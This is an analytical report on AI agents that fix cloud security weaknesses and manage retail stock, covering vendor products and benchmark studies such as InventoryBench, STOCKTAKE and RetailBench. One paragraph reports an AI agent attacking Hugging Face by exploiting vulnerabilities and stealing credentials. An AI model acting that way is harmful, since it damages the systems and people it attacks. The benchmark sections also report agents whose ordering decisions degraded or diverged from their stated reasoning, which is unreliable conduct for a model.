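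The accounts that matter most to a company are often attackers' main targets, so excluding all administrators from an agent's actions would leave a serious gap. A company could instead exclude one emergency account, keep its password offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

### How an agent repairs a weakness

Remediation normally starts with the finding of a weakness that may have existed for months. Wiz, a cloud security company, cites a median of 47 days to patch a vulnerability. Waiting four hours for approval would add less than half a percent to that. In the formula, the loss avoided by not waiting is therefore usually small, so the threshold for acting without approval is high. An exposed payroll file is an exception because each hour of delay gives strangers more time to copy it.

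Consider a rented machine in the cloud that runs a reporting program. The program needs to read one folder, but the machine's access role also allows it to read and delete every customer file. If an attacker took over the machine, those permissions would come with it. An agent could repair this in five steps:

1. It finds the owner and the dependencies. Wiz's software identifies owners from labels on the resource, activity logs, inventory records and the history of who changed the code. The agent also has to find out which programs use the extra permissions.
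2. It proposes a fix, in this case a role that can read only the one folder.
3. It tests the fix, ideally on a copy of the system.
4. It applies the fix, with or without approval.
5. It verifies the result by checking that the weakness is gone and that the reports still run.

In the first step, an agent that checks only 30 days of logs can miss a program that deletes expired files once a quarter. The program's permission will look unused, and if the agent removes it, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, until the program next runs and fails.

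Many companies build their cloud systems from templates written in code, so an agent removing excess permissions from a role may need to change both the live role and the template. If it edits only the live role, the permissions return the next time an engineer applies the template. Editing only the template leaves the live system exposed until then.

It is easy to verify only part of a fix. Wiz says the next scan confirms that an issue is resolved. A scan can show that the role no longer allows deletion, but it would give the same result if the fix had stopped the reports from running, so a person or another check has to test the service itself.

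### Products that prepare fixes and products that apply them

The descriptions below are the vendors' own claims. Some products stop after writing a fix, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed code change that an engineer can review before adding it to the system. By default, the agent from Datadog, which sells monitoring software, only suggests a code fix, and a person creates the pull request. Customers can also let the agent open it.

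Wiz's Green Agent began as a product of this kind. According to Wiz's *Introducing the Green Agent*, it uses large language models to trace a problem to its cause, identify an owner and recommend either "Remediate" or "Ignore", with a confidence score. It then writes the commands or code for the fix. If a step could make a service unavailable, the agent marks it as suggested or optional and includes instructions for undoing it. The agent also considers how the customer handled similar problems. This could save time if the team had good reasons to ignore them, but if the team was just too busy, the agent may recommend ignoring problems that should be fixed.

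Wiz has since added ways to apply fixes. Customers can install ready-made, reversible actions in their cloud and run them with one click, a feature that is in public preview. They can also build automated workflows around the agent, a feature that is generally available. In one of Wiz's examples, the agent analyses a critical problem on a machine with access to sensitive data, and a developer reviews the analysis. If the developer approves, the software removes the machine's excess permissions; otherwise, it opens a ticket for someone to investigate.

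Another Wiz example, labeled "AI-Led", covers low-severity problems in internal tools and ends when the agent opens a pull request, before anything in the running system has changed. A different Wiz page describes a workflow with more autonomy, in which a high-confidence verdict can automatically trigger a fix, such as blocking public access to a storage bucket, and the security team receives a summary afterwards. Lower-confidence verdicts go to a developer for approval. This workflow resembles the AWS bucket script but uses a model's judgment instead of a fixed rule, so its safety depends on how reliable the model's confidence scores are.

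Palo Alto Networks, another security company, announced three agents for its Cortex Cloud product in February 2026. The company's *Why the Future of Cloud Security Is Agentic* (2026) describes an application agent that writes a patch and opens a pull request, and a posture agent that immediately reverses configuration drift in production. Drift occurs when a system's current settings differ from its approved ones. The third agent contains attacks rather than repairing systems, by killing malicious programs within milliseconds. Customers choose which actions need approval.

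Reversing drift restores settings that someone approved, but it can also undo changes that engineers made to a live system on purpose in an emergency. If an engineer opens a network connection at 3 a.m. to get a failed payment service running, an agent that immediately restores the approved settings will bring the outage back. To avoid this, the agent would need information about the emergency, which the engineer may not have written down yet.

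Tamnoon, a cloud remediation company, emphasises testing more. Help Net Security's *Tamnoon introduces skill-based AI orchestration for autonomous cloud defense* describes how Tamnoon's agent, Tami, rates each fix as SAFE, RISKY or UNSAFE for the customer's operations before a developer sees it. A simulator, still in beta, lets engineers try a software patch in a separate environment and check for conflicts with other programs. Tamnoon's experts oversee high-risk cases.

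| Product | What it prepares | What it can apply | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog's agent | A suggested code fix | No change in the cloud; it can open a pull request | Creates the pull request, by default |
| Wiz's Green Agent and workflows | A verdict, a plan and code | Ready-made actions in the customer's cloud | Wherever the customer's workflow requires approval |
| Palo Alto Networks' application agent | A patch in a pull request | No change in the cloud | Reviews and merges the patch |
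| Palo Alto Networks' posture agent | An analysis of the cause and blast radius | Reversal of changed settings in production | Approves the actions that the customer selects |
| Help Net Security on Tamnoon's Tami | A fix with a safety rating | Fixes in the customer's cloud | Company experts oversee high-risk cases |

The vendors offer little evidence that the applied fixes are safe. Tamnoon claims zero production incidents across more than 10 million workloads (programs and services running in the cloud), but its announcement doesn't define an incident or state how many fixes the software applied without a person. The 6 million fixes it also cites are past repairs that Tamnoon used to train the agent. Human experts oversee the riskiest cases, so they are partly responsible for the clean record.

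deSouza reports that Morgan Stanley, using Google's and Wiz's products, cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from a "45-minute window" to mitigation in 90 seconds or less. A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is about 97%, so the percentage and the times may refer to different things. Neither figure measures whether the response was correct.

Wiz cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason to repair systems faster. Wiz says an AI agent performed more than 17,000 actions over four days, exploiting unknown vulnerabilities and stealing credentials. An attacker like that can use a new weakness long before a 47-day patching process fixes it. But four days is also enough time for an engineer to spend an hour checking a fix, if someone has noticed the attack and knows whom to ask.

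## How an ordering agent decides what to buy

An ordering agent has to balance lost sales against the cost of holding stock, much as containment software balances the risk of an attack against the risk of a false alarm. Specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions, worked out how to do this long before language models existed. Many companies still use their formulas, and some of the newest agents are built around them.

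### From a forecast to an order

The standard calculation has four steps:

1. Forecast how much customers will want before the next order after this one can arrive.
2. Add a safety margin, whose size depends on how lost sales compare with the holding cost.
3. Subtract stock on hand and in-transit stock.
4. Order the rest, or nothing if the result is negative.

The first two steps produce a target. A rule that always orders up to that target is called a base-stock policy. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for a common version.

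Suppose a shop orders a product once a week from a supplier with a lead time of three weeks. An order placed today arrives in time for the fourth week's sales, and next week's order arrives a week after that. The goods on hand, in transit and in today's order therefore have to last four weeks. Customers want 100 units a week on average, or 400 over four weeks.

Weekly demand also varies, with a standard deviation of 20 units, a measure of how far a typical week strays from the average. Over four weeks, good and bad weeks partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of total demand grows with the square root of the number of weeks, to 20 × √4 = 40. This assumes that the weeks are independent. If a hot spell raised sales in all four weeks, the standard deviation could be as high as 80.

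The safety margin depends on two amounts. Let *p* be the profit on one unit (not a probability, as in the containment formula) and *h* the cost of holding an unsold unit for a week. One more unit of stock earns *p* if a customer wants it and costs *h* if nobody does. Adding units is worthwhile until the expected gain has fallen to the expected cost. At that point, the probability that the stock covers all demand equals

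*p* / (*p* + *h*)

This ratio is the critical fractile. With a profit of $4 and a holding cost of $1, it is 4/5, or 80%, so the shop should hold enough stock to have an 80% chance of meeting all demand.

If demand follows a bell curve, an 80% chance requires stock 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The target is then

400 + 0.84 × 40 ≈ 434

The last unit has a 20% chance of earning $4 and an 80% chance of losing $1. The expected gain and expected loss are both 80 cents, so a larger order would lose money on average. With 150 units on hand and 200 in transit, the shop should order 434 − 150 − 200 = 84.

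| Profit per unit (*p*) | Holding cost (*h*) | Critical fractile | Target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 50% | 400 | 50 |
| $4 | $1 | 80% | 434 | 84 |
| $19 | $1 | 95% | 466 | 116 |

The formula gives the best answer only if goods arrive immediately and demand follows a bell curve. Baek and colleagues note that when deliveries take time and customers go elsewhere if the shelf is empty, nobody can practically compute the exact optimum, so companies use the target as a good approximation. Real orders also need further adjustment, for example when a supplier sells only in cases of 50 and the shop has to choose between 50 and 100.

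### What happens when the agent forgets in-transit stock

An agent that subtracts only the 150 units on hand will order 284, which is 200 too many. The mistake gets worse if the agent repeats it every week, because three weeks pass before the first surplus delivery arrives and reduces the next order.

Suppose customers buy exactly 100 units a week, and the 200 units in transit arrive in two equal deliveries, this week and next. The forgetful agent would order 1,452 units over six weeks, while a correct one would order 584. At the end of the eighth week, the shop would have 986 units with the forgetful agent, almost ten weeks of sales, and 34 with the correct one.

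Baek and colleagues' version of the formula caps each order at one week's average demand plus a safety margin. In this example, the cap would reduce the mistaken order from 284 units to 133 and leave the shop with 215 units at the end of the eighth week. The cap also slows the response when demand really jumps. If customers suddenly wanted 200 units a week, the shop could still order only 133 until the new sales had raised the average.

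### Errors in the forecast

The arithmetic after the forecast is simple, so much of an ordering agent's value depends on the forecast. Baek and colleagues' basic formula gives every past week the same weight. If demand is 100 a week for 20 weeks and then 200 a week for five, the formula's estimate is only 120. A forecaster who noticed the change would estimate about 200.

Stockouts also distort the data. If the shop has only 60 units and sells them all, its records show sales of 60 even if customers wanted 100. An agent that treats sales as demand will lower its forecast and order less, making another stockout more likely. *Common RFP questions*, a planning-software company's answers to prospective customers, states that RELEX Solutions' software separates stockouts from ordinary demand before forecasting and looks for sudden lasting changes, such as those caused by a competitor closing a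 nearby store. For a new product with no sales history, the software uses the basic level of demand for a similar product.

### Designs that don't use a language model

A formula alone is the cheapest design to run and the easiest to check. An auditor can enter the same numbers and get the same 84 units. But a formula uses only the numbers it was built to use, so it can't, for instance, use a product description to predict that swimwear will sell better in June.

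Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed formula with a policy that software learns by trial and error. The software places orders in a simulation, measures the resulting profit and adjusts its choices over many rounds. The trained policy can use many more variables than the formula, but nobody has written down the rule it follows, so a planner can't check an order by hand.

Amazon's 2022 work on this approach, *Deep Inventory Management*, predates the current wave of language-model agents. Later work includes a 2023 study of Alibaba's replenishment system and *DeepStock* (2025), which added constraints to guide what the software learns. Baek and colleagues cite all three among their examples of a stock model that large companies widely use to recommend orders. Duan, Hu and Jiang point out in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) that such methods need formal modelling and tuning that the average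 small-business manager can't provide.

### A language model that chooses the quantity

In the simplest language-model design, the model receives the stock figures and sales history as text and replies with an order. It can use a calendar date or product description without a programmer writing a rule for each case. However, it has to do the arithmetic itself, including subtracting in-transit stock.

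Baek and colleagues' agent sends the model a separate request for each ordering period. The request contains the stock on hand, orders in transit, past demand and what happened in the previous period. The model returns an order quantity, its reasoning and, if it has noticed a lasting change, a short note for future requests. For example, the note might record that deliveries take three weeks instead of the promised one week.

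The notes let the agent use what it has learned without rereading every earlier exchange, but they can also preserve errors. If the model mistakes three weeks of high sales that happened by chance for a permanent rise in demand, later requests will start from that conclusion. The instructions therefore require the model to record only changes supported by evidence and to delete notes that are no longer true.

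Duan and colleagues argue that a model's fluent answers can hide poor calculations. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the correct costs and lead times, but its orders did not improve significantly, so missing information was not the main problem.

### A language model that works with a formula

Designers can combine the model and the formula by letting the model override the formula's answer or supply its inputs. The choice matters most when a delivery has gone wrong.

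Suppose the shop in the earlier example has 150 units on hand and 200 in transit, but the supplier has lost 100 of those in transit. The formula still includes the lost units, so it gives an order of 84. The shop then has only 334 units for four weeks in which customers will want about 400, and its chance of not running out falls from 80% to about 5%.

A model that can override the formula can notice that the delivery is overdue, write off the 100 units and order 184. Baek and colleagues warn the model in its instructions that the formula relies on the promised lead time, weighs all past sales equally and can't detect lost orders. The model must go through a checklist before it changes the recommended quantity. It can also exceed the cap of 133, which is useful here but dangerous if the delivery is only a day late and the shop ends up with 100 surplus units.

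In the other combination, the model estimates the lead time, the average demand and its variability, and the formula calculates the order. The formula subtracts in-transit stock, so the model can't omit that step. But the model also can't remove the 100 lost units from the calculation. It can only compensate indirectly, for instance by raising its four-week demand forecast from 400 to 500. After the cap, the order would be 158, which is closer to the right quantity. However, the shop's records would then contain a deliberately inflated forecast, which may mislead anyone who later uses it to plan staffing or promotions.

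The cap in this design protects less than it appears to, because the formula calculates it from the model's own forecast. If the model mistakenly doubled the four-week forecast to 800, the cap would rise from 133 to 233. A purchasing manager who wants a limit that the model can't change has to set it separately.

Duan and colleagues describe an ordering system for small businesses whose owners may not know what a holding cost is. One language-model agent interviews the owner and fills in a table of 12 parameters. It asks, for example, whether customers wait for an out-of-stock product or buy elsewhere. Conventional software then calculates a policy, such as restocking to a set level whenever stock falls to a lower one. Another agent explains the result in ordinary language. In simulated conversations, the system's policies cost 32.1% less than those GPT-4o produced alone.

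In Baek and colleagues' tests, the model that could override the formula did best when orders sometimes went missing, and the model that supplied the formula's inputs did best when deliveries were predictable. A firm with reliable suppliers may therefore need a different design from one whose shipments often disappear, and the comparison above doesn't show that a formula should always determine the final order.

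### Walmart's merchant assistant

In March 2025, Walmart announced Wally, a language-model assistant for the merchants who choose which products the company sells (Walmart, 2025). A bread merchant might want to know how demand for high-protein loaves differs between regions, or between stores and online orders. Finding out takes a long time if the merchant has to assemble the reports by hand.

Walmart's *Retail, Rewired* (2025) describes Wally as a data analytics and visualisation platform that helps merchants see which products are running low, understand why and coordinate with suppliers. The merchant still decides what to do. When Walmart announced the tool, it planned to eventually let Wally act for merchants "within configurable guardrails", according to Drug Store News' *Walmart debuts Wally, a GenAI-powered assistant for Walmart merchants*. In May 2025, Walmart was also still "exploring"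 agents for merchandise planning.

None of this explains how Walmart calculates its stores' regular orders. *Retail, Rewired* lists AI tools that pack pallets, load trailers and assign drivers, but none that sets order quantities. The pallet tool uses store orders as an input, so another system or a person must have set the quantities first. Wally may help a merchant notice a shortage that the regular ordering process missed, but this is not evidence that a language model restocks Walmart's shelves.

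### RELEX and automatic replenishment

RELEX is clearer about how its software produces orders. Its replenishment system uses machine learning to forecast demand, usually for each product, store and day. It then calculates order proposals from the forecast, safety stock, current inventory, open orders and lead times. It also accounts for case sizes, spoilage, shelf space and delivery schedules. This is a more elaborate version of the calculation that produced the 84 units, and it doesn't need a language model.

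Customers decide what happens to the proposals. Planners typically review only a small fraction, such as expensive orders, products on promotion, likely stockouts, and items that are new or about to be discontinued. The rest can go through without review. RELEX adds that it is "not unusual" for teams to accept all proposals automatically and monitor the results. In that case, the software orders on its own, within any business rules and limits the team has set.

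RELEX also sells products that it calls agents, and these have less control over orders than the older software does. RELEX Solutions' *Beyond the hype* (2026) lists six for forecasting and replenishment:

- The diagnostics agent looks for the causes of lost sales, spoilage and excess stock.
- The inventory control agent compares strategies, and a planner chooses one.
- The order troubleshooting agent explains why the system proposed a quantity.
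- The product attribute agent finds similar products on which to base a new product's forecast.
- The store support agent answers employees' questions about orders.
- The location clustering agent groups stores with similar sales patterns.

These agents use a language model to reason and conventional algorithms to calculate. RELEX says its agents can adjust settings and start workflows under human guidance, but it doesn't describe any of the six as sending purchase orders on its own. Some could affect orders indirectly. For example, if the clustering agent put a seaside shop in a group of city-centre shops, the shop might get the wrong summer forecast and then the wrong amount of stock.

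If a retailer switched off the language model, the replenishment system could still calculate orders, but planners would lose explanations and suggestions. The automatic replenishment that existed before the agents therefore has the most autonomy over purchasing in this product, and "agent" refers mainly to tools that help people understand or adjust the replenishment system.

Retailers can also connect their own AI agents to RELEX's platform, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *3 Ways to Accelerate AI Adoption*. An agent might only read forecasts or might also change them, depending on the access the retailer gives it.

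### Older automation and the "agent" label

RELEX complains about "agent-washing", the practice of renaming existing technology as AI agents. The complaint is self-interested, since RELEX wants customers to believe its own agents are genuine, but automatic ordering certainly existed before anyone called it an AI agent.

Dollar General, an American discount chain, began testing Shelf Engine's ordering software in December 2022. FoodNavigator-USA's *Dollar General turns to AI based Shelf Engine* (2024) reports that the trial covered 60 stores and then 400. The software built a separate forecasting model for each product, store and day, using sales, deliveries, promotions and other data. Supply Chain Dive adds that the forecasts gave probabilities and that Shelf Engine used profit models to automate ordering. Such software, which a vendor could now call an agent without changing how it works,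 takes the same general approach as the critical fractile, in which the best quantity depends on the range of possible demand and the money at stake.

In August 2026, Dollar General chose RELEX for forecasting, replenishment and allocation across its network, which has more than 21,000 stores and about 18,000 products (RELEX Solutions, 2026). Dollar General's head of inventory said the software would help teams focus on problems that need attention, which suggests that people will handle the exceptions. The announcement describes a planned deployment, so it gives no evidence of how well the system orders.

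Blue Yonder, another large supply chain software company, surveyed executives in 2023 and found that forecasting demand and optimising inventory were among their main uses of AI and machine learning, according to Supply Chain Dive. The survey gives little information about how much autonomy Blue Yonder's own products have, or whether the executives' systems placed orders or only suggested them, but it confirms that firms were using AI for inventory before most vendors began to sell "agents".

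Adoption of the newer kind is less certain. In a 2026 survey by RELEX Solutions, 67% of supply chain leaders reported more confidence in AI for decisions than a year earlier, but only 32% were actively investing in it and expanding its use. RELEX sells AI planning software, so it has a reason to present this as a gap that its customers should close. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) also quotes the technology chief of the American music retailer Guitar Center, who sees potential in AI but says the company still uses traditional purchase orders and shipping notices with its suppliers.

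### Agents that negotiate with suppliers

Language models may bring a larger change to negotiation, because much of that work consists of emails and contract terms that older ordering software can't interpret. The negotiation software company Pactum claims on its website that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms with thousands of suppliers. Modern Retail reports the claim but doesn't explain which AI technique Pactum uses or whether a Walmart buyer approves each agreement. Extending payment terms is also different from deciding how many units to buy, so the claim isn't evidence that Pactum places Walmart's orders.

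Duvo.ai, a European company, says its software reads suppliers' emails about price changes and estimates a reasonable price from the costs of raw materials, labour, transport and packaging, plus an acceptable profit for the supplier. The software then accepts or rejects the proposed price of each product on the retailer's behalf. If a supplier becomes angry or rejects too many offers, it passes the conversation to a person. Duvo.ai's chief executive told Modern Retail that customers can't expect the process to be fully autonomous.

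Gain, an Israeli company, sells a negotiating agent named Natalie that works through Microsoft Teams and Outlook. Gain suggests using it with suppliers that a retailer's buyers have neglected while spending most of their time on the best-selling products. The company advises customers to keep a person involved and to check the agent less often only as they come to trust it.

| Product | Main technique | What it may do without a person |
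|---|---|---|
| Walmart's Wally | Language model with access to company data | Analyse and advise |
| RELEX's replenishment software | Machine-learned forecasts and ordering algorithms | Order within limits, if the customer accepts proposals automatically |
| RELEX's agents | Language model that uses conventional algorithms | Explain, compare options and adjust some settings |
| Shelf Engine | Probability forecasts and profit models | Generate orders |
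| Pactum's negotiation agent | Not specified by Modern Retail | Negotiate terms; the approval arrangement is unclear |
| Duvo.ai | AI that reads emails and estimates acceptable prices | Answer suppliers, with difficult cases going to a person |

None of these descriptions shows a language model choosing quantities and sending orders without limits. Peak's agent comes closer because it negotiates and places orders within guardrails, but that description also comes from the vendor.

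Even an agent that only negotiates can change how much a retailer buys. If a supplier agrees to wait longer for payment, the retailer has less of its own money tied up in stock, and its holding cost falls. In the example, cutting that cost from $1 to 80 cents would raise the critical fractile from 80% to about 83% and the order from 84 units to 89. Once someone entered the new holding cost, the ordering software would buy the extra five units every time it started from the same position.

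## How reliably language-model agents manage stock

Vendors publish little about how often their ordering agents make mistakes. Most public evidence comes from simulations, where researchers can run the same shop many times and compare a language model's orders with those of a formula, a group of students or a near-perfect policy.

### One product, four ways to order

Baek and colleagues compared a formula, a language model and two combinations of them, in which the model either overrides the formula or supplies its inputs. Their test set, InventoryBench (February 2026), contains 1,320 instances, each a complete history of demand and deliveries for one product. In 720 instances, the demand is invented and follows one of ten patterns, such as a steady average, a sudden jump or a gradual trend. The other 600 use sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M. Orders arrive immediately,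 after four periods, or unpredictably. Unpredictable orders take one to three periods and have a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The agent starts with no stock and five past demand figures.

The score is the shop's profit divided by the profit it would have made by meeting all demand with no stock left over. Nobody could reach 1 in practice. The scores below are for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of three models in the study. The three middle columns exclude the instances with missing orders.

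| Method | All instances | Steady demand | Rising demand | H&M sales | Orders that go missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.626 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model feeds the formula | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.537 | 0.218 |
| Model overrides the formula | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.525 | 0.385 |

The model is better than the formula at detecting changes that are easy to describe, such as a rising trend or a lost delivery. The formula performs better when demand is steady, because the model sometimes mistakes random variation for a pattern and changes its orders unnecessarily. The formula also did best when demand was seasonal or changed only in variability.

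The model beats the formula overall only because it does better when orders go missing. When deliveries are predictable, the formula averages about 0.59 and the model about 0.57. In a third of the instances, suppliers lose a quarter of all orders, which is probably far more than a typical retailer experiences. The published scores imply that the formula would beat the model overall if fewer than about 11% of products had such suppliers.

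The formula is also deliberately simple. Baek and colleagues acknowledge a programmer could add statistical tests for trends and sudden changes, although they doubt any one formula could cover every case. A better formula might therefore achieve some of the same gains as the model.

The model's orders change little when the relative costs of running out and overstocking change. When the critical fractile (the ideal share of periods that end with stock left over) rises from 50% to 95%, a shop should keep much more stock. The actual share rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, but only from 74% to 76% with the model alone. Delivery delays prevent any method from matching the ideal share exactly, so the size of the change matters more than the level. A retailer that used the model alone for thousands of low-margin products would pay to store excess stock of each one.

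These averages also don't show how bad the worst results were. The researchers count any loss as zero to keep a few very large losses from dominating the mean, so an agent that loses $10 gets the same score as one that fills a warehouse with goods it can't sell.

### Human habits in the models' orders

People tend to order too close to average demand, even when a larger or smaller order would earn more. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, looked for this habit in five models released in 2024 and 2025. The agents chose stock for a single selling period, 20 times in a row. The researchers described each agent's orders with the equation

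order = average demand + (1 − *α*) × (best order − average demand)

An *α* of 0 means the agent orders the best quantity, and an *α* of 1 means it orders average demand. In the earlier example, average demand was 400 and the best target was 434. GPT-4.1 had an *α* of 0.405, which would give a target of 420. GPT-4o had an *α* of 1 in one version of the task, which would give 400. DeepSeek-V3's *α* of 1.375 would give 387, which is below average demand even though the best target is above it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias toward average demand.

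Instructions to reason more carefully reduced the *α* of one model, Qwen-2.5, from 0.7 to 0.255. The models were also less prone than people to adjusting each order towards the most recent demand.

On a longer task with uncertain deliveries, models erred in opposite directions. Qwen-2.5 held enough stock on average to cover nearly seven periods of demand, yet still ran out in 26% of periods. DeepSeek-V3 held less than two periods' worth and ran out in 54%. A firm that replaces the model behind its agent may therefore change its stock policy without meaning to.

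These models are now old, and their values of *α* probably don't apply to current ones. But good results on one task didn't reliably predict good results on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the best at ordering for a single period, but it produced the most unstable orders when Zhao and colleagues put several agents in a supply chain.

### Four agents in a chain

The test was the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks. Each firm pays to hold stock and pays a penalty for orders it can't yet fill. Small changes in customer demand usually cause large swings in orders at the factory, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

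In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same demand and instructions each time. The results below use the models' default settings, without shared data or spending limits.

| Model | Mean total cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the mean |
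|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The paper's text gives the range in the last column as 26–45%, but its table lists 52% for Llama 4 Maverick, and the table's other figures confirm the 52%.

The researchers compared the models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. They report that GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the student teams' and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. These percentages are only approximate, because applying them to the costs in the table gives two different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's average cost was below both figures, but its worst run cost far more than either. The paper cites earlier research in which experienced managers played about as well as students.

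Results from the Beer Game may also overstate how well the models manage stock. The game has appeared in textbooks for decades, usually with the same jump in demand from four to eight units a week, so their training data may include descriptions of it.

#### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders change from week to week in a single game. Long and colleagues introduced a different measure, agent bullwhip, to describe how much the orders differ when the same game is played again. For a given week, they calculate the variance of each firm's orders across all runs and divide it by the variance for the neighbouring firm closer to the customer:

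ratio = variance of the firm's orders across runs / variance of its customer's orders across runs

A ratio above 1 means that the differences grow as orders move up the chain. Suppose the researchers play the game three times and compare the orders in week 15:

| Firm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.67 | |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 8 | 12 | 10.67 | 16 |
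| Distributor | 0 | 8 | 16 | 42.67 | 4 |

The retailer's orders vary by only one unit either way. The variance of the wholesaler's orders is 16 times the retailer's, and the distributor's is 64 times the retailer's. All three firms order eight units on average, so a manager who looked only at averages would miss the problem.

Agent bullwhip can also grow over time within one firm. If a distributor orders too much in week 5 of one run, it starts week 6 with different stock than in another run and has a reason to order differently again. Across the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, orders varied little at the retailer and most at the distributor and factory, and the variation grew over the weeks.

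To rule out demand as the cause, the researchers repeated the test with customers buying exactly four units every week. The same pattern appeared. They split the variance of orders into two parts:

total variance = variance caused by demand + variance that remains when demand is fixed

Firms have long reduced the variance caused by demand by sharing sales data and smoothing their forecasts. Those methods can't remove the variance that arises when the agent makes different decisions in the same situation.

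#### Why voting didn't help

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order. The orders still varied widely between runs, and some runs included extreme orders. Using the median answer gave similar results.

Voting works when a model's errors are scattered around a good answer, but it can't correct an error that most of the 100 answers share. The researchers think these models lack a stable ordering policy and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or neglecting in-transit stock.

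A bad policy can also make the runs differ even when each vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose a model places a small order when it has nine unfilled orders but a huge one when it has 11. If a small early difference leaves one run with nine and another with 11, all 100 answers might agree within each run, yet the two runs would place very different orders. Voting would make each decision more certain without bringing the runs closer together. Spending limits and further training did reduce the instability, because limits change what the agent can order and training changes how it decides.

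### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent can run up high costs because it missed a problem or because it noticed the problem and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test designed to separate these failures. An agent manages one product for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six conditions can go wrong without the agent being told directly: customer demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and access to the Suez Canal. Each week, the agent reads imperfect clues, such as how long ships are waiting for a berth, then places an order and must write down its reasons.

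Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, so an agent that recognises a problem early can avoid most of these losses cheaply.

The researchers compared each agent with two programs that received the same information. One follows a base-stock policy and ignores the clues. The other uses the clues to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action. They define the agent's skill as

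skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the probability program)

In one scenario, costs were $9,101 with the simple rule, which ignored every clue, $6,932 with the probability program and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude saved $562 compared with the rule, and the program saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means that the agent did worse than the rule.

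In July 2026, the researchers ran four models once in each of 50 scenarios. A smaller language model read the agents' written reasons and recorded which problems they named.

| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

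All four models usually identified a problem in the week it began, but two of them would have done better on average if they had ignored the clues. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the simple rule in more than half the scenarios but did worse than it on average, because its bad results were much worse than the rule's.

The agents failed by doing too little and by doing too much. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested. It had been out of stock for two weeks but ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, even though those units were stuck in the same congestion. It ended the scenario with four weeks out of stock, costing $660–$823 per week. The probability program kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

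DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week closure of the canal. It locked in its freight price for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, although customers wanted only about 20 a week and 117 units were already in transit. The holding costs continued long after the canal reopened.

The result would matter to a firm that judges its agent by its explanations, because in both cases a correct description of the problem accompanied a poor order.

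Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models are worse at acting on problems than at noticing them, but their evidence is incomplete. The detection rate carries no penalty for false alarms, so an agent that named all six problems every week would score 100%. Some of the money that the two weaker models spent on protection may have gone on problems that didn't exist. This is less of a concern for Claude Sonnet 5, because about nine in ten of its air shipments coincided with a real disruption in the scenarios where it did worse than the simple rule. The probability program also had an advantage, because it used the true odds of each event while the models had only a description in words.

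When problems lasted many weeks, the agents ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which they had correctly identified a problem. Across all scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out in 34% of the difficult weeks it diagnosed correctly and 19% of those it didn't. The rate was higher in correctly diagnosed weeks because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts, not because the diagnosis itself caused them.

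### Running a business for 180 days

Errors have more time to accumulate when an agent runs a whole business. In Vending-Bench (2025), an early test of this kind, an agent ran one simulated vending machine for 2,000 messages. According to Deb and Krishnan's summary, the agents eventually stopped behaving coherently, and not simply because they had run out of room to store the conversation. A later version lasts a simulated year, and in another, several agents compete.

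#### RetailBench

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products, using grocery sales records to model demand. The agent sets prices, orders stock, chooses among five suppliers for each product and decides which 40 products to display. It starts with 30,000 units of money and pays 600 a day in rent, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 50 days.

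Only two of the seven models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept the shop in business for the full 180 days. One lasted 130 days and the other four lasted between 58 and 73, not much longer than an agent that never opened the shop. GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth of any model, 24,351, but this was less than it started with. A hand-written policy finished with 131,510 and sold about twice as many units as GPT-5.5. That policy could read information hidden from the models, so their mistakes explain only part of the gap.

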